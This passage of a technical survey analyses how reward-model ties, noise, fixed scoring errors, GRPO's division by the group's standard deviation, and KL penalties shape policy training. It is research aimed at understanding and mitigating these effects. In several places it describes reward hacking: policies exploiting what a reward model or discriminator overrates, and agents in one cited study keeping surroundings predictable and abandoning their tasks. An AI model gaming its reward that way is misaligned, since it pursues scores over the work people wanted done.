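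Near-ties and random errors should push accuracy towards 50% but, apart from chance fluctuations, not below it. A clear dip below 50% means the discriminator usually scored the student's answers higher than the teacher's, which suggests the student had learned to produce something the discriminator overrated. The teacher's answers are not always better by human standards, and Ma and colleagues kept retraining the discriminator, so these results don't carry over directly to a fixed model of human preferences.

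### Reading accuracy from gold scores

Many simulated studies publish only the average gold score over training, but its direction also contains information about ranking. Let $q(y)$ be the gold reward of an answer and $\bar q_t$ its average under the current policy. Under the idealised update described earlier, without a KL penalty,

$$\frac{d\bar q_t}{dt} = \sum_y q(y)\,\pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r_t\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(q,r)$$

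The average gold score rises as long as the answers the reward model scores higher tend to be better. It levels off when the reward model's scores no longer correlate with quality, and falls when the answers it scores higher tend to be worse.

A plateau could therefore mean that the policy's answers have become equally good, or that the reward model can no longer rank them. Equally good answers would make the covariance zero, and random errors would leave it near zero on average, so neither would explain a sustained fall. On this approximation, the late fall in Gao and colleagues' simulation means that their reward models' scores had become negatively correlated with quality among the policy's current answers.

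The negative correlation is evidence of fixed errors, but it doesn't show how they arose. The errors may have appeared because the policy left the reward model's training distribution, or the reward model may always have overrated certain rare answers that reinforcement learning then made common. The approximation is also limited because, in a real language model, an update based on one answer changes the probabilities of others, including answers to other prompts.

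Gold scores can also reveal changes that a fixed test misses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared off-the-shelf judges with judges trained to agree with a gold judge, which agreed with human votes on 79% of held-out pairs. On a fixed set of answers, the best training method raised a judge's agreement with the gold labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. The study then trained policies with 4-billion-parameter judges of both kinds. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the policies' gold scores crossed late in training, so the policy trained with the judge that was more accurate on the fixed set did not have the higher gold score throughout.

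Accuracy on a benchmark with prompts unlike those used in training can be even less useful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to produce smaller improvements in the policy. Accuracy on answers to the training prompts predicted improvement much better.

The table compares the studies that bear most directly on changes during training, along with Lu and colleagues' earlier measurement.

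| Study | Policy | What the study measured | What follows for the three explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Before, during and after PPO | Gaps between scores | Cannot rule out any of them |
| Huang and colleagues | Late in reinforcement learning | Near-identical scores | Cannot rule out any of them |
| Zhang and colleagues | One group during training | Spread and scoring noise | Cannot rule out any of them; noise is a further cause of errors |
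| Lu and colleagues | Two policies before reinforcement learning | Agreement with people | Rules out convergence during reinforcement learning |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Successive policies in a toy task | Agreement with the true reward | Favours distribution shift over similarity and equal quality |
| Ono and colleagues | Language model, every 50 steps | Agreement with a gold model | Cannot separate them, but accuracy depends on the policy's path |
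| Ma and colleagues | Successive students | Teacher's answer scored above student's | Similarity or equal quality alone should not push accuracy below 50% |
| Gao and colleagues | Successive policies | Average gold score | Equal quality cannot explain the fall |

None of these studies reports how often a fixed reward model ranks a language model's near-duplicate answers the same way people do at successive checkpoints. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need only about 360 pairs with a clear winner at each checkpoint. Finding those pairs would take the most effort, because several people would have to judge each candidate pair to separate real differences from ties, and more of the candidates would be ties as the policy converged.

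## What the policy update does with small reward differences

Near-tied scores can slow learning almost to a stop, or they can produce updates of the usual size that consist mostly of error. The outcome depends largely on whether the update rule divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the difference between GRPO and its close relatives. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each score with the mean of the others in the group but doesn't divide the difference, and neither does Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right").

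Take two invented groups of four Kyoto plans, one from early in training and one from late.

| Early score | Minus the mean | Late score | Minus the mean | After division, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.842 | −0.0045 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.845 | −0.0015 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.848 | +0.0015 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.851 | +0.0045 | +1.34 |

The late scores have a spread of 0.0034, about 67 times smaller than the early spread of 0.22. Without division by the spread, the late advantages are also about 67 times smaller. With it, the two groups have identical advantages, so a gap of 0.009 changes the policy as much as a gap of 0.6 did. In a group of two, only the order of the scores affects the advantages, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Scores of 0.850 and 0.851 then have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1.

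### Slow learning without the division

For a single prompt, the size of the undivided gradient has a ceiling proportional to the score spread:

$$\|g(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

So if the spread falls to a tenth, the ceiling does too. A gradient that starts small might still grow quickly, and Razin and colleagues prove that it can't. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the policy sits on a plateau that is flat for some distance around it. The time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount $\gamma$ is then at least

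$$t_\gamma \ge C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}(r(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the length of the answers and the network. The bound holds for gains in true quality as well as for gains in the reward model's own score.

Dividing every score by ten lowers the variance a hundredfold and raises the lower bound on training time by a factor of 4.6. The actual slowdown can be greater. With no KL penalty and very small steps, training on the smaller scores follows exactly the same path but takes ten times as long. The theorem uses the variance at the start of training, but without a KL penalty any point in a run can count as the start, so the theorem also applies to a converged policy.

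This analysis assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so it partly compensates when the spread of rewards shrinks on every prompt at once. It can't compensate for a single prompt with a narrow spread when the other prompts in the batch have wide ones.

This is how a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. It might rank every possible Kyoto plan correctly, but give nearly equal scores to the plans the policy is likely to write, with large score differences only for plans it almost never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that learning can then be arbitrarily slow. They also construct a reward model that misranks almost every pair of answers but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good answer far above everything else. The time the policy takes to find that answer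 is inversely proportional to the answer's starting probability.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that only penalizes overspending will give varied scores to plans from a policy that often overspends, and nearly the same score to every plan from a policy that has stopped doing so. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models is better can differ between two such policies, even if the policies start with equal true quality. A policy late in training is in effect a different policy from the one it started as, so a reward model that worked well at first may later do little to improve it.

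### The experiments on reward variance

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a proxy for true quality. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia. A sixth ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together. They put all the reward models on one scale, so that variance would not just reflect the units, and correlated each model's properties with the gains after one pass through the training prompts.

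| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in its own score | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm, because they come from just six reward models, one of which was perfectly accurate but had its rewards deliberately squeezed close together. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on Pythia's answers, with variance falling from 0.63 to 0.31 and accuracy from 66% to 59%. We can't tell from those five which property mattered, so the evidence that variance is a separate cause comes mainly from the perfectly accurate model, which raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones.

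Training directly on ArmoRM's scores gives some further support. The scores had a variance of 0.26, and for the first couple of passes one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than they did. In longer runs the imperfect models lost this advantage, as the true reward from training on them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

In the experiment described earlier, with several starting policies and four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO in this setting. The variance theorem doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, but a reward model can also suit one policy better than another because it ranks that policy's answers more accurately.

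### Full-sized updates from small differences

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem in image-generation models. Reward models gave tightly clustered scores to similar images from one prompt, and GRPO's division turned the small gaps into large advantages. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage". Scores kept rising during training while the images got worse. One reward model led the policy towards oversaturated colours and another towards unnaturally dark pictures.

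Dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, keeps the update from shrinking as scores converge, but doesn't make it explode. The differences being divided shrink along with $\sigma$, so the squared advantages in a group of $G$ answers always add up to $G$, unless all the scores tie. The paper's formula can suggest otherwise because it shows the gradient growing in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the division, since the proposed remedy replaces scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, which brings in a different reward model and still divides by the standard deviation.

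In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each score as true utility $f$ plus an error of variance $\tau^2$, so the variance of a group's scores is roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Dividing by the square root of this variance gives every prompt the same total influence, even if nearly all of its variance is error. They predict that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

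They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts using a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It also made the policy's answers slightly more varied, with 2.28 distinct answers per prompt instead of 2.08, though the model had given 5.28 before training. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

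This is the best evidence that the division hurts with a learned reward model, but it comes from one training run per setting. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, which might account for some of the gain. Because the reward model was a trained one, the division magnified fixed errors rather than scoring noise.

### Scoring noise

Some of a prompted judge's error is random. Suppose this scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the stable spread (the spread without that noise) shrinks as the answers converge. The next table splits a typical advantage into the parts due to stable differences and to noise.

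| Stable spread | Undivided: stable part | Undivided: noise | Divided: stable part | Divided: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a matching lower limit on the noise in GRPO's gradient. If $\hat g$ is the gradient estimated from $K$ answers and $g$ is its expected value, then

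$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2$$

This noise grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance, as they describe, but only up to a point. The variance in the denominator includes the scoring noise, so the fraction can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when the scores are all noise. The last column of the table levels off for the same reason.

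Dividing all of a group's scores by the same number leaves the ratio of stable part to noise unchanged, but it changes how much the group counts relative to other prompts. Suppose a batch contains one prompt from the table's first row and one from its fourth. Without the division, the fourth-row prompt adds noise of 0.01 to a batch whose main signal is 0.10. With the division, its noise is 0.96, about as large as the first-row prompt's signal.

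Wang and colleagues also sorted prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each quarter. The copy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles, and the copy trained on the next quarter solved 19.5%. The copies trained on the two lowest quarters solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The copies learned less from low-variance prompts, but the comparison doesn't show whether noise obscured real differences or whether there were hardly any differences to learn from.

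### When the division helps

Razin and colleagues find the update too small when scores are close, and Li and colleagues find it too large. Both can be right because they analyse different update rules. An update that isn't divided by the spread of the scores moves the policy slowly when that spread is small, whatever the cause. Dividing by the spread keeps the update from shrinking, so its usefulness depends on what share of the spread reflects real differences in quality.

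That share is highest with a reliable checker. If seven of eight answers to a mathematics problem pass and one fails, the failure is worth learning from, and the division raises the failed answer's advantage from −0.88 to −2.65. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why these larger steps are safe. With right-or-wrong rewards, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to the reward variance. Low-variance prompts therefore have smoother objectives and tolerate the longer steps that the division produces.

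In the paper's experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, models with 1.5 billion parameters learned better with the division than without it. The benefit appeared mainly in the middle of training, when variance differed most between prompts. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear difference. The paper's theory assumes exact gradients and error-free rewards, so it doesn't apply to a judge whose scores are mostly noise.

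Right-or-wrong rewards also limit how much the division can magnify differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, calculates that with such rewards and groups of eight, the division scales one untied group at most 1.51 times as much as another, because an untied group's standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. Fractional rewards can be magnified much more. When the reward for an item was the share of 40 people who had named it, a hit on an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40, a forty-fold magnification that the study calls a worst case. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, while another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally. A learned reward model's scores can differ by even less than one fortieth.

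Random mistakes by a right-or-wrong checker have a milder effect. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse rewards that flip at random. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and a tenth of all verdicts flip. Under their formulas, the average difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer falls from about 10 to 2.6, because the flips shrink the true difference in rewards and keep the standard deviation well above zero. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy still improves on the reference policy as long as the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1, but settles at a lower success rate than with clean rewards.

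### Fixed errors

Scoring noise pushes the policy in a different direction each time, so its effects partly cancel. In the simplest case Wang and colleagues analyse in *RAGEN-2*, updates are purely random, and the distance the parameters move grows with the square root of the number of steps. Ten thousand such updates move the policy about as far as a hundred that all point the same way. Their noise bound leaves out fixed errors because they count everything repeatable in a score as signal.

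The division matters most for fixed errors, because it lets a small one spread as fast as a large one. Imagine that all Kyoto plans are equally good, but the reward model gives slightly higher scores to plans that open with a greeting, and half of the policy's plans do. Under the idealised update from earlier, without the division, greetings take about 15 units of time to spread from 50% to 99% of plans if the score gap is 0.3, and about 1,500 if it is 0.003. With the division, and groups large enough to show the true spread of scores, they take 1.4 units for either gap. The learning rate sets the unit, so times with the division can't be compared with times without it.

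Other variation in the scores slows this takeover because it increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. For the gap of 0.003, scoring noise of 0.01 would lengthen the takeover from 1.4 units to about 15. Real differences in quality would have the same effect, so the danger is greatest when a fixed error accounts for almost all the remaining variation in the group's scores.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, produced something close to this in language model agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based world. Finishing a task earned 10 points. Wang added a small reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next, with a coefficient of 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, this reward was the main thing that still varied, and the division cancelled its coefficient:

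$$\frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $s_i$ is the prediction score of attempt $i$, $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave equally large advantages, and all three runs collapsed. The agents learned to keep their surroundings perfectly predictable and stopped completing tasks, with final success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of runs without the extra reward.

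The prediction reward was deliberate rather than a reward model's mistake, but a small fixed error would go through the same formula. Wang concludes from a comparison with random noise of matching variance that variation within the group can't cause such a collapse unless the policy can also exploit whatever varies.

### Exact ties

In an exactly tied group, every advantage is zero. The implementation of *TRCA* (2026), a training method for agents, has a special rule that sets these advantages to exactly zero so that rounding errors can't be magnified. A tied group then affects the policy only through the KL penalty, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found to dominate the update on such prompts.

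He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured how common ties are when models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters train on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. They report that 28% to 45% of groups collapsed, meaning that the standard deviation of the group's rewards was below one millionth. Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. However, the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model on hard problems would have both more ties and lower accuracy even if the ties did no harm.

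With a continuous reward model, this measure would almost never detect a problem. The late Kyoto group's spread of 0.0034 is thousands of times above the threshold, so the group would count as healthy even if its ranking were random. With a judge that scores in whole numbers, a group can switch abruptly from giving no signal to counting as healthy. If eight plans all score 8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge gives one of them a 9 by chance, that plan gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

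### Changing the update rule

Developers can change how much narrow groups affect the policy update without changing the reward model. The table shows five rules applied to the best plan in each of the two groups from the start of this section, as if those groups were the whole batch.

| Rule | Early group | Late group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 | Small errors count in full |
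| Don't divide | 0.30 | 0.0045 | Small real differences teach slowly |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 1.90 | 0.028 | An answer's weight depends on the rest of the batch |
| Add a floor of 0.05 to the denominator | 1.10 | 0.084 | The floor has to suit the scale of the scores |
| Skip groups with a spread below 0.01 | 1.34 | 0 | Small real differences teach nothing |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation is the simplest change, and Li and colleagues' results favour it for learned reward models. But it brings back the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe, and the results can be poor when rewards are reliable but rare. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, GRPO reached 70.9% on the navigation game FrozenLake, while Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, reached 23.2%. The two were nearly equal on three other tasks. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length, so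 the change to the standard deviation may not explain the whole gap.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the overall step size steady without enlarging the small reward differences within narrow groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that this rule gave steady improvement under fractional rewards, but that its 2-billion-parameter model did better when each group had its own scale. Ge and colleagues likewise found that one scale for all prompts worked less well than GRPO's per-group scale in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

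DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, skips exactly tied groups and replaces them with new prompts. This loses no reward signal, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the model has already generated the discarded answers. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on training with very large models, describes ways to reduce ties. Searching more widely for different answers cut the rate of ties by 17%, and with all the paper's methods applied, about 5% of groups still tied.

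*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves that removing answers with near-zero advantages barely changes the expected update. This result doesn't cover skipping groups with nearly tied rewards under GRPO, because their advantages are as large as any other group's. Skipping such a group removes a substantial contribution to the update, which helps if that contribution was mostly error and hurts if the reward model could still rank the answers correctly.

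In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues kept only the prompts with the highest reward variance, enough to make up 90% of each batch's total. Averaged over four tasks, this raised peak success by 6.9 percentage points with PPO, 3.7 with GRPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO. The smaller gain for Dr. GRPO makes sense, because groups with small reward differences already have little effect on its updates. Scoring noise also adds to variance, so the filter can keep a prompt just because the judge scores it erratically. When Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake's outcomes more random, the filter's advantage disappeared at 80% randomness and above. Skipping groups can also fail to fix the underlying problem. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, runs that skipped the all-fail groups still finished 9.9 points below the baseline.

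Ge and colleagues propose a gentler version that samples each prompt with probability proportional to its current score spread. Prompts with a narrow spread still get full-sized updates, but less often, so on average they count as much as they would without dividing by the spread. This method had a small lead at 7 billion parameters.

When ties are common, He and colleagues instead create a signal by adding made-up rewards to tied groups before computing the mean and standard deviation. If eight answers are all correct and the made-up reward is 0.5, every answer gets an advantage of about +0.35. Accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points in their experiments. But the method can't favour one tied answer over another, and in an all-correct group it makes the policy more likely to repeat what it already does.

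El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards by estimating how often the reward model wrongly accepts or rejects an answer and adjusting the update accordingly. With existing reward models, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The method needs reliable labels to estimate the error rates. It also assumes that errors are random among right answers and among wrong answers, which is false if the reward model always accepts answers containing a certain phrase.

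GRPO programs already add a small constant, typically around one millionth, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant works as a floor, leaving advantages almost unchanged in wide groups and shrinking them in narrow ones, ideally those whose spread is no larger than the judge's noise. With a floor of 0.05, the greeting that earned an extra 0.003 would still spread, but it would take about 78 time units to reach 99% of plans, compared with 1.4 under ordinary GRPO. *Pref-GRPO* makes the same objection to shrinking or clipping advantages, saying that these methods slow the policy's movement towards a reward model's biases but don't change its direction.

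## How the KL penalty interacts with small reward differences

Without a KL penalty, even a tiny gap between two answers' scores eventually determines which one the policy keeps producing. With a penalty, training has an end point, where any further gain in reward would be smaller than the added penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The coefficient β determines how much a small score gap has changed the policy by then.

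### The best policy under a penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, define a policy that reweights the reference policy's answers by an exponential of their scores:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

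Taking logarithms shows that $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$ for every answer. Substituting this into the objective gives the form that Zhang (2026) uses in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, provided the model can represent it.

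For two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The table shows how much the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer.

| Score gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 403 | about 10¹³ |

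Reward gaps much smaller than β have little effect, while gaps several times larger than β nearly eliminate the lower-scoring answer. The effect depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so multiplying all scores by ten is the same as dividing β by ten. Values of β from studies with different reward scales therefore aren't directly comparable.

The formula applies in the same way to real and spurious reward gaps. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork V1 scored Barbora Strýcová 6.5 points above Hsieh Su-wei, although they won the same title together. With β = 1, that gap multiplies Strýcová's odds relative to Hsieh by 665. Raising β to 9.4 would limit the factor to 2, but would also reduce Djokovic's gain over Jack Sock, who won nothing, from a factor of about 40 million to 6.5.

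If two answers have the same score, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy, whatever β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) lists this as one reason training loses diversity. An answer that the reference policy gives a tenth as often as another needs a score advantage of $\beta\ln 10$ to become equally likely, which is 0.12 at β = 0.05.

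### Why updates stop while scores still differ

Rearranging the logarithm of the optimal policy gives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log Z$$

Under the optimal policy, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every answer. Suppose two Kyoto plans score 0.90 and 0.85, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.05. The optimal policy gives the first plan 73% of the time and the second 27%. The penalty lowers the first plan's score by 0.019 because that plan became more common, and raises the second's by 0.031 because it became rarer, so both end up at 0.881.

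The policy gradient weights each answer by how far its penalised reward is above or below the average. At the optimum, every answer has the same penalised reward, so the expected update is zero even though the reward model still scores the first plan higher. A flat reward curve under a KL penalty is therefore not evidence that the reward model scores the answers equally.

If the update doesn't divide the scores by their standard deviation, the expected gradient depends only on each answer's average score, so random scoring noise doesn't shift this balance. A fixed error in an answer's score changes that average, which shifts the balance by the factor in the table.

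### How much score spread survives

With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta$, the optimal policy reweights the reference policy's frequency of each score $r$ in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the spread of its scores depends on the upper end of the reference policy's score distribution.

| β | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Gaussian | Pass/fail, half pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
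| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.00005 |

With uniformly distributed scores and small β, the policy's answers score close to the maximum of 1, with a spread of about β. Typical gaps between answers are therefore also about β, so their probabilities differ noticeably but no answer dominates. With pass/fail scores, many answers share the maximum, and the spread vanishes much faster as β shrinks.

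With Gaussian scores, the spread doesn't shrink at all. Reweighting a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ gives another Gaussian with the same $s$ and a mean of $\mu + s^2/\beta$, because there are always better answers to move to. At β = 0.05, the average in the table would rise by 5.8 standard deviations, to scores that the reference policy reaches about four times in a billion answers. Real training would run out of such answers to sample, so this can't continue for long. If the upper tail is longer than a Gaussian's, the spread can even grow.

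A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that scores will be widely spread or that the reward model can rank the remaining answers. In the uniform case with β = 0.05, the restriction-of-range formula given earlier predicts that a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality would fall to about 0.23.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

The exponential also determines which of a reward model's errors matter. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true quality of the reference policy's answers is uniform between 0 and 1. A function $f$ maps true quality to the reward model's score, and it can reorder the answers in any way that keeps the scores uniform between 0 and 1.

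Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the reference policy depends only on β, so every reward model moves the policy equally far. What differs is the average true quality:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$. The formula averages quality using weights $w(u)$ that grow exponentially with the score. Because quality is uniform, this average is also the win rate, the chance of beating a random answer from the reference policy.

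Which errors matter changes as β falls, as we can see by applying the formula to three reward models. The first ranks every answer correctly, the second reverses the order of the best 10% of answers, and the third reverses the order of the other 90%.

| β | Weight on the top-scoring 10% | Win rate, all correct | Win rate, best 10% reversed | Win rate, other 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 58% | 58% | 47% |
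| 0.1 | 63% | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 99% |

When the KL penalty is strong, reversing the reward model's ranking of the bottom 90% of answers does far more damage than reversing its ranking of the top 10%. As the penalty weakens, errors in the bottom 90% stop mattering and errors in the top 10% determine the win rate. If the reward model reversed the ranking of the best half of answers, weakening the penalty would raise the win rate to a peak of about 63%, then lower it to 50%, no better than before training.

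Zhang and colleagues' curves have the same shape. When the reward model misranks the best answers, the win rate looks acceptable at small KL divergences but collapses at larger ones. When it ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly, the win rate quickly approaches the optimum. When it ranks the best 40% correctly, the win rate stays close to optimal even if the rest are ranked as badly as possible.

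This result is a strong reason to care about resolution among good answers, and the paper uses it to motivate refining grading rubrics. But raw scores rarely satisfy the uniform assumption. If they were Gaussian, for example, the size of the score gaps would matter as well as their order. The function $f$ gives equally good answers equal scores, so the theorem leaves out the spurious gaps that Viswanathan and colleagues measured. The theorem also describes the optimal policy, which a real training run may not reach.

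### Dividing by the spread weakens the penalty

GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ but normally leaves the KL term undivided. If $\sigma$ is treated as fixed, the objective for one prompt is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\sigma} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

The effective coefficient is therefore $\beta\sigma$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that it shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer. At β = 0.04, a default they cite from a popular training library, the effective coefficient is 0.009 for the early Kyoto group from the previous section and 0.00013 for the late group. The penalty is weakest on prompts where the scores are close together, and there a small scoring error can account for most of the spread.

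The division also makes the size of a reward gap almost irrelevant. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 0.003. Without the division, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 gives the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time. With the division, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for GRPO with large groups puts that share above 99.9%, whether the gap is 0.003 or 0.3.

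In groups of two, random scoring noise makes the size of the gap matter again, because the answer with the higher average score no longer wins every comparison. The same gap of 0.003 would give that answer 98% of the probability without noise, and 89% if each score had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A fixed error doesn't have this moderating effect, because it shifts an answer's score by the same amount every time.

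These results are approximations that ignore clipping and describe policies that have stopped changing. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's usual penalty estimate has a different gradient from the standard KL divergence and acts like the divergence with the two policies swapped. The exponential formula therefore doesn't exactly describe GRPO's optimum, though the effective coefficient is still $\beta\sigma$.

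Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keeps the standard KL divergence and analyses pass/fail rewards, also without clipping. If the old policy succeeds with probability $p$, the next optimum multiplies the odds of success under the reference policy by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Repeating the step can lead to more than one end point, but Mroueh proves that every end point has a higher success rate than the reference policy.

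In Mroueh's experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.1, the average success rate on mathematics problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The formula predicts nearly certain success even on problems that the starting model solves once in ten thousand attempts. Either training stopped well before the predicted end point or the starting model almost never solved many of the problems, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than the final success rate.

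Some programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales both, and β still sets their relative weight. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) criticises this because the weight on the penalty then varies between prompts and over training. That variation is useful when scores are nearly tied, because the penalty grows along with the magnified score differences. But near the optimum the penalised rewards are almost equal, so the division could magnify the small differences that remain.

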